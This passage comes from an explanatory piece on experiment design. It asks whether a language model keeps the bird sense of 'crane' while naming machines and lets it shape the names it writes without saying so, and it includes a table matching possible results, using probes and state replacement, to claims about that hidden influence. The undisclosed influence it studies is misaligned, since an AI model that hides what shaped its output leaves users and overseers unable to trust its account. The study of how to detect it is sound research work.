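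A reliable double difference would be good evidence that the order in which the model received the information affected the names it wrote. It would not show where the model stored the bird reading, or whether it kept the reading from "crane" or formed it again while writing the list. If there was no difference, the outsider couldn't tell whether the bird reading was absent, unused or too weak to detect.

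The outsider can also check whether the replies mention the bird. If the rate of bird-like names goes up and no reply mentions the bird, the model has failed to disclose the influence in at least some of them. The experiment can't identify which ones, because it measures an effect across thousands of names. In the invented results with the context last, about 3 of every 12 bird-like names would have appeared for a hoist as well, 4 more appear with "crane" in either order, and 5 depend on the late context, but nothing in the list shows which group Heron belongs to.

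### Result patterns

The table relates possible results to the four claims that the bird reading is present in the model's states, that later computation uses it, that it changes the output, and that the model does not disclose this effect. It assumes that the model selected the machine, that the controls worked, and that "names differ" means a double difference in bird-like names across many words.

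| Result | Present | Read | Changes output | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The probe finds only the word; names don't differ; replacing states has no effect | No evidence | No evidence | No detectable effect | Doesn't arise |
| The probe finds the bird; names don't differ; replacing states has no effect | Supported | No evidence | No detectable effect | Doesn't arise |
| Replacing states changes the bird score at later words, but names don't differ | Supported | Supported | No detectable effect | Doesn't arise |
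| "Crane" gives more bird-like names than "hoist", equally in both orders | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear: could be puns or association | Unclear |
| Names differ, but replacing the states at "crane" makes no difference | Not shown at "crane" | Not shown | Possible, by another route | Unclear |
| Names differ; nobody can examine the states | Inferred | Inferred | Supported | Supported if no reply mentions the bird |
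| Names differ; replacing states removes the difference; no reply mentions the bird | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Names differ; replacing states removes the difference; the replies say that some names refer to the bird | Supported | Supported | Supported, perhaps as a deliberate pun | Contradicted for those replies |
| "Crane" gives fewer bird-like names when the context is last; replacing states removes the drop | Supported | Supported | Supported, as avoidance or suppression | Supported if no reply mentions the bird |
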